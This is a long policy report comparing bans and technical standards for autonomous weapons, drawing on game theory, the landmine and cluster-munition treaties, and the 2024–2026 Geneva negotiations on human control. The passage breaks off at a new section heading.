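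Computer Weekly argues that major powers have little incentive to give up weapons with so many uses because of risks that are still partly hypothetical. They also worry about being the only ones to give them up. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, except for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber warfare. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

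Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian disarmament official, thinks this caution is short-sighted. In *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), he argues that the proposed prohibitions would cover only weapons that people cannot control or use lawfully, and that the military advantage of such weapons is unclear at best. He adds that a state that waits for everyone else to join accepts that it may use weapons it believes to be illegal. His point about military advantage is convincing for a drone that attacks at random, but less so for the weapons tested in Zaporizhzhia and Crimea, whose makers evidently expect an advantage from removing the pilot.

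### A game between two states

In a simple game that illustrates the problem, two rival states each decide whether to deploy autonomous weapons or restrain themselves. The numbers are invented and show how much each state values each outcome, with State A's value first.

| | State B restrains itself | State B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

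If B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. So A does better by deploying, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both deploy and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it fits the arms race that Sauer feared. He wanted a verifiable ban while nobody had the weapons, because everyone would then benefit from staying out of the race.

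Now suppose a state that deploys alone gets only 2.5, because other countries shun it or its weapons kill its own troops. If B holds back, A does better to hold back too, since it gets 3 instead of 2.5. The same is true for B, so mutual restraint is now stable.

Mutual deployment is also still stable. If A expects B to deploy, it should deploy too, because deploying is then worth 2 and restraint only 1. A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and deployment is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds. If A thinks the probability is lower than that, it will deploy, even though it would prefer that neither did.

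Ukraine could hardly be that confident in Russia, and it also has more to lose than the game assumes. If holding back alone means losing the war, that outcome might be worth 0 instead of 1. Ukraine would then need to be 80% confident that Russia would hold back too.

### Whether a ban or a standard changes the payoffs more

A ban works mostly by deterring violations. Journalists and foreign governments can easily understand it, so a state that breaks it should attract more blame. A standard that still allows many useful weapons mostly makes compliance less risky, because a state that keeps its final guidance and supervised defences is at less of a disadvantage if its rival cheats.

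The same game can represent both effects. Suppose a permissive rule raises the value of being the only state to comply from 1 to 1.75.

| Rule | Value to a lone violator | Value to a lone complier | Confidence in the rival needed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 1 | No amount is enough |
| Broad ban with strong stigma | 2.5 | 1 | 67% |
| Permissive rule with a clear line | 2.5 | 1.75 | 33% |
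| Permissive rule with a vague line | 3.25 | 1.75 | No amount is enough |

On these numbers, states need only half as much trust in each other to keep a permissive rule as to keep a broad ban, provided that violations still attract the same blame. If the rule is so vague that a violator can plausibly claim to have complied, some of the blame disappears and the lone violator gets 3.25. This is more than 3, so deploying is again the better choice whatever the rival does. The rule in the third row could be a precise standard of control or a narrow ban that does not cover final guidance. Whether it is called a standard or a ban matters less than whether outsiders can recognise a violation and whether a state can cope with following the rule while its rival breaks it.

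Stigma may have less effect than assumed. Computer Weekly notes that many states already violate humanitarian law with little consequence. A government that has invaded its neighbour and come under heavy sanctions may not care much about being blamed for how its drones choose targets. Stigma should have more effect on countries that depend on others. Germany, for instance, could make limits on autonomy a condition of paying for Ukraine's drones, and a treaty that covered transfer would oblige it to do so.

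Accidents make autonomous weapons less useful to the states that deploy them, whatever other countries think. An executive in Ukraine's drone industry told Wired, according to Computer Weekly, that jamming had caused another company's autonomous machine gun to fire indiscriminately. Armies do not want such weapons near their own soldiers. But engineers will fix some of these faults, so this reason for restraint may weaken.

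### Breaking the rule under fire

Suppose a brigade has drones that need a pilot to lock them on to a target. The enemy brings in stronger jammers, and the pilots lose the link five kilometres short of the road they are trying to block. The brigade's engineers can change the software so that the drones search the road for military trucks on their own. This would violate both a strict standard of human control and a broad ban, but the commander would have a strong reason to do it immediately.

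A looser standard might permit the change if the road is empty of civilians and the search is short. The brigade could then widen the search a little each week, always maintaining that its officers knew enough about the area, and no single step would look like a violation. A prohibition on targeting people is harder to erode this way, because at some point somebody has to program the drone to attack them. That would not take long, though, because Ukrainian companies train small AI models that they can quickly update, and some of these can already recognise infantry. The ability to recognise people also doesn't prove a violation, since a drone could use it to avoid them.

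Outsiders would also struggle to prove that an army had flipped what Sauer calls the "software switch" to full autonomy. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could tell from the wreckage because the drones had no antennas and Russia had not encrypted the computer, but the next violator may be more careful. CSIS reports that Ukrainian manufacturers already encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it, which would also prevent inspectors from reading it.

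Inspectors could not easily track the supply of parts instead. Nvidia denies selling its computers in Russia but admits that resellers offer them widely and that it cannot trace each one. According to The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence reported in August that it had found the same model in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings showing that the computer was made in March 2025, long after Western export restrictions took effect.

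Quick detection matters because it shortens the violator's advantage. In the original game, a state that deploys alone gets 4 until its rival notices and does the same, after which both get 2. If the rival catches up halfway through the war, the violator averages 3, no more than it would have had by keeping to the agreement. Software makes catching up easier, because the rival can change its own drones as fast as the violator did. That speed also makes the agreement fragile, since a false report of cheating could lead both sides to abandon it within days.

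### Restraint and the risk of escalation

States don't always deploy what they can build. Ukraine had good reason to hand decisions to machines as early as possible, but its forces kept people in charge of attacks while automating almost everything else involved. Valle reports that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for the military. The United States and Britain have decided to keep AI out of the command and control of their nuclear weapons, a decision that Computer Weekly cites as a welcome limit.

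Some of this restraint may be due to inability. CSIS said full autonomy had not reached the battlefield by early 2025 mainly because the technology was immature, and both sides began testing it in attacks once the technology improved. The ban on blinding lasers is a better example of restraint by choice, but Sauer, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, concedes that autonomy is much more useful militarily. Recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty also suggest that frightened states will take back a weapon they had given up. Support for autonomous weapons has also become more open. Sauer wrote in 2016 that no country had vigorously defended developing them, but ten years later the defence minister of a country at war said that only autonomous weapons could ensure the world's security.

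States' best selfish reason for restraint is the danger of losing control of a crisis. Sauer warns that two enemies' autonomous systems may react to each other in ways that nobody could have tested beforehand, and faster than anyone can intervene. Swarms of small, stealthy weapons could also make a surprise attack easier, and a government that thought such swarms threatened its nuclear forces might feel pressed to act first. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), Amy McAuliffe also worries that the incentives to deploy more autonomous drones will push humans out of targeting completely.

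These dangers give both states a reason to want an agreement, but not necessarily a reason to hold back alone. Suppose the risk of escalation lowers the value of mutual deployment from 2 to 1.5. Each state would still rather deploy than be the only one without the weapons, which is worth 1, so both deploy and end up worse off than before. If the risk is so great that mutual deployment is worth only 0.5, a state that expects its rival to deploy should hold back. But if a lone deployer still gets 4, each side will try to deploy first and leave the other to back down, as in a game of chicken. For restraint to be the better choice whatever the rival does, the value of deploying alone must also fall, say to 2.5. Nuclear command may come close to this case, because handing it to a machine offers a fairly small advantage and risks a catastrophe. A drone that can reach a tank protected by jamming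 offers an obvious advantage, and the soldiers who launch it are unlikely to think it will start a larger war.

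## Landmines: technical limits in 1996 and a ban in 1997

Armies once treated anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close, as an ordinary part of their defences. In May 1996 the Convention's parties agreed on technical limits for these mines, and in September 1997 a large group of states meeting outside the Convention adopted a complete ban. No other weapon allows so close a comparison of regulation and prohibition, although many states joined both agreements, which makes their effects hard to separate.

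### What the 1996 protocol required

The Convention had included rules on mines since 1980, but the problem kept growing. Delegates began to revise the rules in Vienna in September 1995, ran out of time, and finished in Geneva on 3 May 1996. The revised rules, known as Amended Protocol II, are in the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996).

Plastic mines with almost no metal are very hard to find with a detector, so the protocol prohibits their use. Every anti-personnel mine must return a signal at least as strong as that of 8 grams of iron. Armies can make older mines comply by attaching metal to them before laying them.

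The protocol also limits how long mines scattered by aircraft or artillery can stay dangerous. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. A back-up, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in a thousand of all those scattered still works after 120 days.

Soldiers can still lay long-lived mines by hand, but only in an area that they mark, monitor and fence off to keep civilians out. They must clear the mines before abandoning the area, unless another state's forces take over the responsibility. Outside such areas, hand-laid mines have to meet the same time limits as scattered ones.

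This standard is far more exact than any definition of meaningful human control. An engineer can measure the signal from a mine, and an officer can see whether a fence is standing. Military powers that refuse the ban also accepted this standard. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, lists Russia, the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea among the protocol's parties, and China belongs to it too. Two premises of the case for a standard therefore held for mines, since states wrote a precise rule and opponents of a ban agreed to it.

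### Why many states wanted more

The conference's final declaration cited an estimate that mines were killing or maiming "hundreds of people each week", most of them unarmed civilians. Given that toll, the protocol had serious weaknesses. Governments could delay the detectability rule for old mines, and the self-destruction rules for existing stocks, for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998, or until December 2007.

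An army also no longer had to maintain its fences or clear its mines if enemy action forced it out of the area. This exception was reasonable for soldiers under fire, but it applied at the very time when civilians were likely to be fleeing across the same ground. The definition covered only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, which left room to argue about whether it included mines with more than one purpose. Each government policed its own forces. The parties promised to punish serious violations and consult one another every year, but they created no inspectorate.

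Defenders of the limits could answer that full compliance would have prevented much of the harm, since a mine that stops working after four months cannot kill a farmer ten years later. But poor armies with large stocks of old mines could not easily replace them, and soldiers would have to watch a fence for as long as the mines last.

The campaign wanted a comprehensive ban in any case. Six aid, medical, veterans' and human rights organisations had founded it in 1992 after seeing what mines did where they worked. Even the diplomats who adopted the protocol declared that states should strive for the "eventual elimination" of anti-personnel mines.

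### A treaty outside the Convention

The Convention's parties could not reach consensus on a total ban, which UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* gives as the reason for the separate treaty. Canada invited states that favoured a ban to a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated. Austria supplied the drafts, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997.

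In Oslo, a two-thirds majority could approve the text, so no single country could block it. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, permission to keep mines that protect anti-tank mines, and a right to withdraw in wartime. The other states refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also did not join.

Negotiators adopted the treaty on 18 September, and 122 countries signed it on 3 December. Its parties may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land. These rules apply even to mines that are fenced off or that self-destruct. The treaty took effect within 18 months of its adoption, while the protocol took 31 months even though it needed only half as many ratifications. Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to follow the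 same route.

### Results in numbers

| | 1996 protocol | 1997 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Just over 100, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan | 162, including none of those five |
| Long-lived mines | Allowed in fenced and monitored areas | Prohibited |
| Stockpiles | No general duty to destroy them | 94 states have destroyed more than 55 million mines |
| Production | Allowed | Prohibited; 36 former producers had joined by 2025 |
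| Trade | Restricted | Prohibited, except for purposes such as training and destruction |

The stockpile figures come from ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). Production has also become rare. Of the 51 countries known to have produced anti-personnel mines, only 12 still produced them or had not renounced production by late 2025. All 12 were outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing mines.

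The casualty record is less encouraging. If "hundreds" a week in 1996 meant at least 200, mines were killing or injuring more than 10,000 people a year. The latest Landmine Monitor recorded 6,929 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that at least 1,955 of them died. The demining charity MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports a 10% rise in casualties since 2024.

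The fall since 1996 is uncertain because the older figure is a rough estimate and the Monitor counts only the casualties it can record. The Monitor's yearly figures are more consistent with each other, though researchers may have become better at finding cases. Common Dreams, an American news site, quotes a total of 165,724 casualties from 1999, when the treaty took effect, to 2024. That averages about 6,400 a year, slightly fewer than in 2025.

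Half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the treaty. Many people in Syria encountered explosives left from the war as they returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Armed groups are also a large part of the problem. Improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, compared with 1,540 from factory-made anti-personnel mines, although casualties from factory-made mines had tripled since 2020.

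### How much of this is due to the ban

The destruction of stockpiles is the best evidence that the treaty achieved something the protocol did not. The protocol let governments keep mines in storage, while the treaty required them to destroy their stockpiles by a deadline. Nearly all complied, but Greece missed its 2008 deadline, Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline, and both still had stocks in 2025. It is hard to believe that the 94 states would have destroyed 55 million mines without a treaty, although some might have scrapped old mines anyway, and the states that needed mines least were probably the most willing to join.

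The treaty deserves less credit for the decline in trade. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and the 1996 declaration welcomed national moratoria on production and export. Public pressure for a ban may have contributed to those decisions, but the treaty came later and could not have caused them.

Nobody can say with confidence how many lives either agreement has saved, because casualties also depend on many other things, such as wars beginning or ending, refugees returning, and clearance teams finding old minefields. Governments spent $1.07 billion on clearance, aid to victims and related work in 2024. The United States was among the three largest donors, although it does not belong to the 1997 treaty. Parties have also been slow to fulfil their duty to clear land. Of the 32 with current deadlines, 26 have been working on it for at least 20 years.

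The protocol's successes are harder to see because casualty figures don't include people who were spared when a mine destroyed itself after 30 days as designed. The protocol may therefore have prevented more deaths than its critics allow, but the number cannot be determined from those figures.

### The evidence on stigma

The mine ban gives some support to Human Rights Watch's argument that stigma influences countries outside a treaty. The ICBL lists Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States as having stopped producing anti-personnel mines. In 2022 the American government promised to follow most of the treaty's rules, except in connection with the Korean peninsula.

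UN votes also suggest that support for the treaty extends beyond its members. The General Assembly's yearly resolution in support of the treaty received 142 votes in 1997 and 173 in 2024. The treaty had only 164 parties at the time of the 2024 vote, so at least nine of the states that voted in favour had not joined it. More than a dozen countries joined the treaty after voting for such resolutions. However, a vote in favour commits a state to little. Singapore voted in favour in 2024 while explaining that a blanket ban might be counterproductive. Russia, which had abstained for years, voted against the resolution in 2024.

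War has weakened some governments' restraint, and others never seem to have shown any. In November 2024 the United States announced that it would send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, although its 2022 policy ruled this out. Myanmar's armed forces have used mines every year since the Monitor began in 1999. Russia has laid them across large areas of Ukraine since 2022, causing hundreds of casualties. Stigma seems to work best on governments that care about their reputation and can manage without the weapon.

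Russia's conduct also counts against relying on the protocol, because Russia is a party to it. To prove a violation, outsiders would often need to know what type of mine Russian soldiers laid, whether they fenced and watched the area, and whether fighting had forced them to leave. Few investigators can find these things out near a front line.

Breaches of the ban are easier to recognise than breaches of the 1996 technical limits. Ukraine told the treaty's other members in April 2025 that it did not produce anti-personnel mines, but ICBL found social media posts that suggested otherwise. In one, a group described making mines with 3D printers in its own workshop. The ban evidently did not stop this production. But making any anti-personnel mine violates the treaty, so researchers did not have to examine the mines' batteries or find out where soldiers had laid them to recognise a breach.

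### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

For more than 25 years no state left the treaty. On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland announced similar plans two weeks later. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for changes in its security.

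The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated they will start making mines. Almost all the other members have stayed in the treaty, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, so it now has 162 parties.

The military case for leaving the treaty was not obvious even to the armies concerned, which had not spent years asking for landmines back. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said that there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". He also said that mines do little against mechanised infantry and that watching minefields around the clock would take many soldiers. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty. In 2022 the Finnish Defence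 Forces did not regard mines as a critical capability. Finland has not published its latest review, so the governments may have had good reasons to change their minds.

The treaty's withdrawal rule may have encouraged them to leave early. A state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains a member until the war ends, so a government that thinks it might need mines has a reason to leave while it is at peace. Ukraine is already at war, so it could not withdraw until the war ended. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until then, arguing that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it joined. ICBL replies that the treaty does not permit suspension and that its drafters wrote it to apply in war.

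Protests did not change the five governments' minds. At least 22 individual states objected, as did the African group, 101 Nobel laureates and more than 80,000 people who signed a petition. The ICBL still called other members' public reaction relatively muted. Before leaving, all five had voted for the yearly UN resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines, but their disapproval did not stop them from wanting the weapon once they felt threatened.

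None of the five had to leave the 1996 protocol, which still obliges them to use detectable mines and to fence off long-lived ones. This is a point in favour of regulation, because governments that fear invasion can keep following a rule that allows fenced minefields along a border. They can do so partly because the rule permits what they want to do. Having both agreements was also better for civilians than having the ban alone would have been, since the states that gave up the stricter rule still have to follow the weaker one.

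Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the 2025 casualty total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The withdrawals can hardly explain that total, because the first took effect four days before the year ended.

### Whether the campaign drained the technical talks

There is little sign that the campaign to ban mines weakened the protocol, as it should have done if work on a ban takes effort away from work on a standard. The campaign began more than a year before the General Assembly welcomed the request for a conference to revise the old rules, and the two efforts then went on side by side. Representatives of 70 non-governmental organisations attended public meetings in the final round in Geneva.

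Some of the same governments worked on both agreements. Mark Moher, a Canadian diplomat, chaired the drafting committee for the protocol and led consultations on its compliance rules, months before Canada called the meeting in Ottawa. In the treaty's preamble, which the National Academies Press reproduces, the ban's supporters welcomed the protocol and called on states to ratify it early.

The campaign may have made the protocol stricter. States that wanted to keep their mines had good reason to show that tougher limits would be enough, and many delegates would have found it awkward to go home with nothing while the public was calling for a ban. However, the conference documents do not show what any government would have accepted without that pressure.

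Work on technical limits made less progress after 1997. In 2006 the Convention's parties failed to agree on comparable limits for anti-vehicle mines. A few determined opponents could have blocked the text however much time everyone else spent on it, though campaigners and sympathetic governments might have achieved more if they had not been busy with the ban. Canada could likewise have spent 1997 trying to improve the protocol, but it would have needed the consent of governments that had just refused to go further.

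### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

The Vienna conference could not finish its work on mines, but it did agree to prohibit blinding lasers. A committee discussed the draft at five meetings, and the delegates adopted it by consensus on 13 October 1995, the same day they postponed the mine talks. So requiring consensus does not always prevent a ban, even when the major military powers take part.

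The ban on blinding lasers was easier to agree on because no army had yet fielded the weapon and because the ban covers only use and transfer, not development or production. A laser meant to find ranges or disable sensors does not by itself break the rule if it incidentally blinds a soldier. States could therefore give up an undesirable use of lasers while keeping the useful technology. A ban on autonomous weapons could work similarly if it prohibited a specific use that armies did not much want.

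Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over an area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians later, much as mines do. MAG says the mine treaty inspired the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which states also negotiated outside the Convention. The ban exempts some weapons that carry fewer than ten heavy submunitions, if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target and has electronic safeguards against being left live. States therefore treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as part of what made it safer.

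With cluster munitions, the ban came before the attempt at regulation. In 2011 the Convention's parties considered a protocol that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980 and set conditions for newer ones. Its supporters, led by the United States, argued that it would at least bind countries with large stocks. About 50 states, most of which had joined or signed the 2008 ban, objected that a weaker agreement would make the weapons seem legitimate again, and the talks failed.

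This is better evidence than the mine case that a ban can hinder a standard. Many states that had accepted the ban's strict rule were unwilling to endorse a looser one. Lack of time was not the obstacle, since diplomats had spent years on the draft protocol. When Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban in March 2025, there was no equivalent of the 1996 mine protocol to limit its use of these weapons.

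### How autonomous weapons differ

The mine treaty's prohibition resembles a rule about human control. A Claymore mine, which fires steel balls in one direction, is lawful if a soldier sets it off by remote command but prohibited if the victim sets it off through a tripwire. Investigators sometimes struggle to tell afterwards how a device was triggered. ICBL reports that local media in Myanmar often use the word "landmines" for roadside bombs, many of which an operator detonates.

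Most anti-personnel mines have no use except to be set off by a victim, so governments can count them and destroy them. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that software can switch on or off. No state would agree to destroy every drone that could become autonomous, because pilots still control many of them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could instead require states to delete the software, but they could keep a copy.

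Strong armies also have more to gain from autonomous weapons than from mines. A mine is cheap and stays in one place, which makes it attractive to armed groups and thinly stretched defenders, while a rich army usually has other ways to stop infantry. Autonomous drones can search for an enemy, and a country with better sensors, software and factories can expect to use them better than its rivals. The American government stopped exporting mines years before any treaty required it, but it is now setting up a military command to field unmanned weapons faster.

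## The Geneva talks of 2024 to 2026: a standard written by consensus

From 2024 to 2026 the expert group tried to write a standard of human control before states had decided whether they wanted a ban. Its mandate was to draft elements of an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a declaration or something in between. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, combined states' proposals into a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. The draft was not binding and did not prohibit weapons that target people. The talks gave opponents of a ban a good opportunity to accept a serious standard, if they are willing to accept one.

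In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In their *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), the countries conceded that the draft was a work in progress but considered it coherent enough to fulfil the group's mandate. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots counted more than 70 such states, 66 of them parties to the Convention.

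### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 contains four prohibitions. The first three concern use and follow fairly directly from existing law. States may not use autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as inherently indiscriminate ones. They may not use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires, and they may not direct one at civilians. The fourth goes further, because humanitarian law mostly governs use. Under it, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, apart from the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures.

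None of these prohibitions mentions human control. The draft of November 2024 had included a ban on using autonomous weapons without context-appropriate control and judgement, but a year later control had its own paragraph. It describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary to keep the use and effects of the weapons within international law. States "should" ensure it through measures that include these:

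- They operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
- The people responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, including by learning during the mission.
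- Someone can deactivate it in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

This is a reasonably good summary of what Article 36, the ICRC and others had asked for. It lists the factors that distinguish a search of 2 square kilometres from a search of 200. It also allows for jamming, since a tank-hunting drone that loses its radio link could satisfy the fourth measure by disabling itself. Because people are not objects, the last measure advises against sending a drone to attack riflemen, even on an empty ridge.

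But the draft's word "adequately" does not settle hard cases such as the search of 20 square kilometres with a one-in-four chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. The measures are also only recommendations, so even if states copied the paragraph into a treaty, a government that ignored one of the measures could argue that it had broken no rule.

### What the group kept and what it cut

Delegates worked on the draft again at the March 2026 session, which Varella (2026) covered in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The chair circulated a new version in June and a draft report in July, and proposed further changes in August. The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September.

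On the second day Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch, urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or a stronger one, and warned that anything less would undo their progress (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The states adopted a weaker text. On Friday afternoon the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the group agreed on the report early on Saturday.

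Human Rights Watch listed most of the cuts afterwards. France named several other gaps the following week, when the Convention's parties met to prepare for their Review Conference, where they decide on future work.

| Provision | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Prohibited | Kept |
| Making, stockpiling and transferring such weapons | States "shall refrain" | Cut |
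| Human control | Needed for compliance with international law in general | Kept, but tied to the law of armed conflict |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Cut |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | None of significance without a person | Absent |
| Attacks only on military objects | Recommended | Dropped by July 2026 |
| Legal reviews | For new weapons and for significant modifications | Kept for new weapons; no rule on modifications |
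| Testing | Should include realistic simulations | Technical details absent |
| Design and development | Must take the prohibitions and measures into account | Cut |
| Accountability | States and people remain responsible | Kept, with gaps on how to apply it |

The report also lacks the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which Human Rights Watch had wanted to keep. The December draft had left them out too, but the chair restored them in 2026, and they were still in the text on the Thursday of the last week. The rule on changing mission parameters may have disappeared even later, because on the Friday afternoon Turkey was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on that subject.

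In *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), the Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 described the outcome as a lowering of the threshold for human control. That is broadly right, although states kept the requirement of control itself. They removed much of the detail that would let anyone check whether a government had met it.

Human Rights Watch still judged the weaker report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. By its count, 76 states now supported negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties.

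### Who asked for the cuts

Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States. The record of the last week shows that Turkey and India also pressed for important cuts, and that several supporters of the draft wanted softer wording.

Turkey asked the group to delete the paragraph against making and transferring unlawful weapons. It argued that a non-binding text should not legislate on procurement and industrial policy, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the morning of 2 September. India objected that humanitarian law generally prohibits use, not manufacture, and regretted that the earlier exception for countermeasures was gone. Ukraine, which supported the draft overall, asked whether the paragraph was meant to work like the absolute prohibitions in treaties on weapons of mass destruction.

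The chair removed it the next day. In the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he explains that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the change. Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that buyers would pass the weapons on to others.

The dispute over the four words was about what a commander needs to know. Pakistan made the best case for them. A commander has to judge in advance whether an attack will be lawful, which is possible only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable and reliable. If something goes wrong, investigators can find out who was responsible only if they can trace and explain what the weapon did. If an autonomous drone strikes an ambulance, for example, investigators without a usable record may never learn whether its operator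 chose too large an area, an engineer wrote a bad target profile or the program failed.

Russia had said that morning that it did not understand what the words would mean in practice, and had offered to work on definitions. The United States also had serious concerns about the paragraph. India could accept "predictable" and "reliable" but not "explainable" and "traceable", which have no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. Turkey pointed out that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a learning system, and wanted to put "adequately" before the words. France suggested the same, and Australia and Singapore supported it in the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. Britain wanted to drop "traceable" because engineers use it for the history of a system's data and decisions, which "explainable" partly covers. Ukraine, which is at war and relies on drones, called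 a requirement of predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense".

A compromise on "adequately predictable and reliable" therefore looked possible. Even the American proposal would have had states test the reliability of their weapons. Yet the adopted report refers to none of the four ideas. A single refusal would have been enough to block them under the consensus rule, but the public record does not show whose refusal was decisive, because the parties did much of the bargaining in informal evening sessions.

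Russia and the United States also wanted to delete the paragraph on design and development. Russia thought the rule on legal reviews already covered it, and the United States said it was unclear what states were supposed to do. Russia also opposed a duty to maintain internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations, saying that it interfered in domestic affairs. Pakistan answered that the word "internal" left each government free to choose its own procedure. The chair then shortened that paragraph to what he considered its essence.

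Some objections improved the text. The draft had stated that humanitarian law applies regardless of the technology, and the United States pointed out that mines and incendiary weapons have their own rules. The chair accepted the correction. The opponents also agreed with parts of the draft. India and Turkey accepted the paragraphs on bias, including automation bias, without changes, while the United States wanted to connect them more closely to the risk to civilians.

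Most of these disputes reflected a larger one, which the Philippine delegate described as a division into two camps. One camp held that existing law is enough and that the text should restate it accurately, while the other wanted additional measures for weapons that create new problems. Ireland said that humanitarian law "is a floor, not a ceiling". The ICRC cited the 1996 mine protocol, which restates the general law and then adds technical rules for mines.

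That protocol is good evidence that the Convention can go beyond existing law. The figure of 8 grams of iron was not in the law of armed conflict until states put it in the protocol, and the United States, Russia and India all joined. But they were accepting limits that an engineer could measure, on a weapon that was already injuring large numbers of civilians. In 2026 the same governments would not keep the word "predictable" even in a non-binding text.

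### What counts as an autonomous weapon in the new text

In the report, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". They must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

Before the group adopted this wording, the chair read out how it should be understood, in a statement recorded in the United Nations transcript for 4 September. Under his reading, whether a system counts depends on what it can do, not on what its makers designed it for or what it mainly does. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. No delegation objected when he invited comments. A naval gun built to stop missiles would therefore probably count if it could also kill the crew of an aircraft, even if it only ever fires at missiles.

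This reading closes a loophole like the one the words "primarily designed" left in the 1996 protocol's definition of an anti-personnel mine. A manufacturer cannot avoid the description by calling a drone an anti-equipment weapon. However, the chair's explanation is separate from the text, so a government could later argue that it never agreed to that explanation.

Writing on EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls the description a mixed success. Earlier drafts referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which covered only components that the weapon needed to work. In Sari's example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was clearly not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. The chair told delegates that it meant much the same and avoided a term they understood in different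 ways, but Sari doubts this.

The difference matters most for networks. One sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere may classify it, and the nearest drone may attack it. The components can change from one strike to the next, so nobody can say in advance which of them make up "the weapon". Sari adds that a component might count as part of the weapon merely because it can contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the legality of sensors and analytical software as they now do for weapons, and it is unclear whether the delegates intended this.

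SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that the group's draft description of autonomous weapons would not cover software that only supports people's targeting decisions. On Sari's reading, the same program might fall outside the description when it recommends a building to an officer and inside it when it sends the coordinates to an autonomous drone. The people in the building would need a careful check just as much in the first case.

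The word "capable" is also hard to apply to software. Some drones wait for an operator's approval only because a setting requires it. If such a drone already counts as "capable" of attacking alone, the description covers many weapons that people still control. If it counts as capable only after an army changes the setting, outsiders may not notice the change.

### Turkey's understanding of "control"

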